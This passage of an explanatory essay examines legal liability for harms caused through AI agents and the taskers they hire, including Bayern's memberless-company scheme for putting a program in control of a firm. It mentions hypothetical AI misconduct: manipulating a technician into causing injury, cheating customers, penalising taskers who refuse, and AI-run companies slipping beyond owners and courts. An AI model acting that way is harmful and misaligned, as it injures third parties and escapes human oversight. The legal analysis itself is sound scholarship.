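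If a harmful job gets past every check, existing law often determines whether a company is responsible. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so someone hurt by the falling shelf could claim from the wholesaler or its insurer, regardless of whether a person or an AI suggested moving the tomatoes. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company commits a crime if the way it organises its work causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care and senior managers played a substantial part in that breach.

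A customer is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent tasker, so courts would have to look at the customer's own conduct. Under a well-known American test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose reading a load plate costs $20 in lost time, and skipping it carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $2 million injury. The expected loss is $200, so someone should read the plate. The test is much harder to apply to an agent that invents unpredicted errands, because nobody knows *P*.

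Krook proposes changes for each of the people involved. Several of these changes use strict liability, which makes someone responsible for a harm even if they did not intend it and were not careless.

| Party | What Krook proposes | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | strict liability for commonly known risks, and an offence of deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards | researchers bypass safeguards in order to test them |
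| Tasker | a duty to take reasonable care when working for agents, and strict liability for commonly known risks | a tasker may see only one harmless errand |
| Developer | liability for a reckless company culture, and strict liability for risks to society as a whole | the harm may come from an anonymous user or from several companies' models |

For users, he suggests borrowing from England's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers responsible for animals that escape their control. He would hold users strictly liable if they knew that their agent was dangerous. But the act requires such knowledge only for some animals. The keeper of a dog is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous, whereas the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if it has always been gentle. Under the dog rule, the first victim of each new kind of misbehaviour by an agent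 would have no claim. The tiger rule would give that victim a claim, but even users with small requests, such as for 50 paperclips, might need insurance.

For developers, Krook draws on an Australian approach called Systems Intentionality, which infers a company's intentions from its policies and working practices. In English criminal law, a company's guilt has traditionally depended on the guilt of a senior person who represents its "controlling mind and will", and in a large developer no such person may have known enough to be guilty. Under the Australian approach, a company that released an agent without proper testing could be reckless even if each employee had seen only a small part of the work. The same approach would apply to the haulage firm if it rewarded punctuality and never checked its drivers' hours.

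He compares strict liability for developers with the rules for chemical manufacturers, who are liable for what leaks out of their plants. The EU has moved in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People who are injured must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act contributed to the harm, so a developer could not avoid liability by blaming the tasker who carried the package.

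The victim would still have to prove a defect. An agent looks defective if it cheats customers after a user asks it to make money legally, but it may not be if it follows a criminal's disguised instructions, since no developer can block every trick. In that case the user is guilty, but the police would have to find them.

### A tasker who could not have known

Krook proposes strict liability for taskers in his introduction and conclusion, but his detailed discussion supports a milder rule that keeps the existing test of knowledge and adds a duty to take care. The difference matters to someone who collects a sealed package from a post office, because under strict liability they could be liable even if they took care and didn't know what was inside.

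Suppose one errand in 100,000 is secretly part of a crime, and a tasker who runs such an errand is fined $50,000. The expected cost is 50 cents per errand. The tasker can't reduce this by being careful, because the package is sealed and opening someone else's mail may itself be a crime. The tasker can only charge 50 cents more or stop doing such work. A customer with a criminal plan will pay the extra 50 cents, so the rule would punish an innocent person without making the crime less likely.

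Strict liability for taskers might even make crimes harder to solve. A tasker who realises from a news report what was in the package could be the best witness the police have, but calling them would amount to a confession.

A duty of care avoids both problems because it requires only what a tasker can do. In Krook's example, an agent asks somebody to accept a huge transfer of money. A sensible person would ask questions first, and a court could fairly blame someone who didn't. Strict liability suits a chemical manufacturer better than a courier because the manufacturer chooses what goes into the tanks and can afford to check them.

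### Companies without people

All these rules depend on there being a person or a company to sue. Lawyers have long wondered whether a company could exist with nobody in charge of it. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986 a company that, with outsiders hardly noticing, replaced its workers with machines, let computers make its decisions and finally bought back all its own shares.

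Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, later argued that American law already allows something similar. He set out his method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). It uses a limited liability company, a common type of business whose owners are called members.

1. A person forms a company and becomes its only member.
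2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company and then leaves it.
4. The company continues without members, and the program in effect controls its property and contracts.

The legal person would still be the company, not the program, but the company's own rules would require it to follow the program. Under a model statute that many states have used, such a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this.

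Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, calls companies controlled by an algorithm "algorithmic entities". In his 2018 article of that name, he warns that they would appeal to criminals and be hard to deter, since nobody inside them fears prison. He also doubts that governments would stop them. States and countries compete for company registration fees, and a company can avoid one state's rules by registering in another.

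Critics doubt that the method would work. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argues that Bayern reads the statutes in a way that their drafters never intended and that courts would be unlikely to accept. This seems plausible, since a judge would have strong reason to dissolve a company that had no members and had harmed people. But a court can act only after someone has noticed the company and complained, and by then the company may have hired people and bought what it needed.

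Registration rules can help earlier. British companies must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from a rule that would have made them report their real owners.

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws don't obviously prevent Bayern's scheme, which doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to preventing it, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company.

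*How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (Bryson, 2018) argues that making AI a legal person, so that victims could sue it, would make things worse. Penalties work on people because people dread prison, isolation and poverty, but an AI system need not. Companies could then use AI persons as shell companies, which would take the blame while their owners kept the money. Bryson would instead punish whoever chose to let the system run by itself, and require logs of its decisions so that a court could see what happened.

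Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that the law can define responsibility in any way, and could hold both an AI and the people behind it responsible, so that nobody could escape responsibility by blaming the AI. This answers the worry about shell companies well, but it leaves open what holding the AI responsible would add. Krook describes one possibility, an "A-corp" that would group all of a user's agents into one legal entity that can sign contracts and pay fines. A court could bankrupt it, which would stop those agents from hiring anyone. But the money would still have come from the user, who might then set up another A-corp.

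The memberless company may matter less in practice than the legal debate suggests, because an AI can get the same contracts and bank account through an owner who always follows its advice, and no law forbids taking bad advice. Andon Labs needed no legal workaround to sign the lease for the shop that Luna runs. But depending on an owner is a weakness for the AI, because the owner can change their mind and has something to lose in court. The main danger of Bayern's scheme is that it would remove the owner.

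### Manipulation and dismissal

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the ways an AI might influence people who have not agreed to serve it. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

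Parts of this ban fit harm caused through people well. It includes harm to someone other than the person the AI manipulates, so it could cover a chatbot that tricks a technician into wrecking a boiler and injuring a colleague. It also applies when a technique has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't the aim, so a regulator need not prove that anyone planned the result.

But the ban covers deception and emotional pressure, not honest persuasion or ordinary pay, so it doesn't apply to most hiring or most company instructions. An agent that offers a tasker $20 to collect a package has not impaired anyone's judgement, even if the package is dangerous. A driver who follows a work order from his manager has probably not been manipulated in this sense either, and an AI doesn't need to manipulate someone who already believes in its cause. The act's duties for users also don't apply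 to private individuals who use an AI for personal purposes, although the developer is still covered.

In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to dismiss someone entirely to AI. This affects the company route indirectly, because an employee who refuses a strange instruction has less to fear when a person must decide whether to fire them and can ask why they refused. People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out Luna's first dismissal, which shows how such a decision can work. The law protects employees much less if the person deciding approves whatever the software recommends.

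The ban covers dismissals but not instructions, so an AI can still draw up the schedule, set the pace and choose the shelf for the tomatoes. A ban on firing employees also does little for taskers, because an agent can punish one who refuses an errand by never hiring them again.
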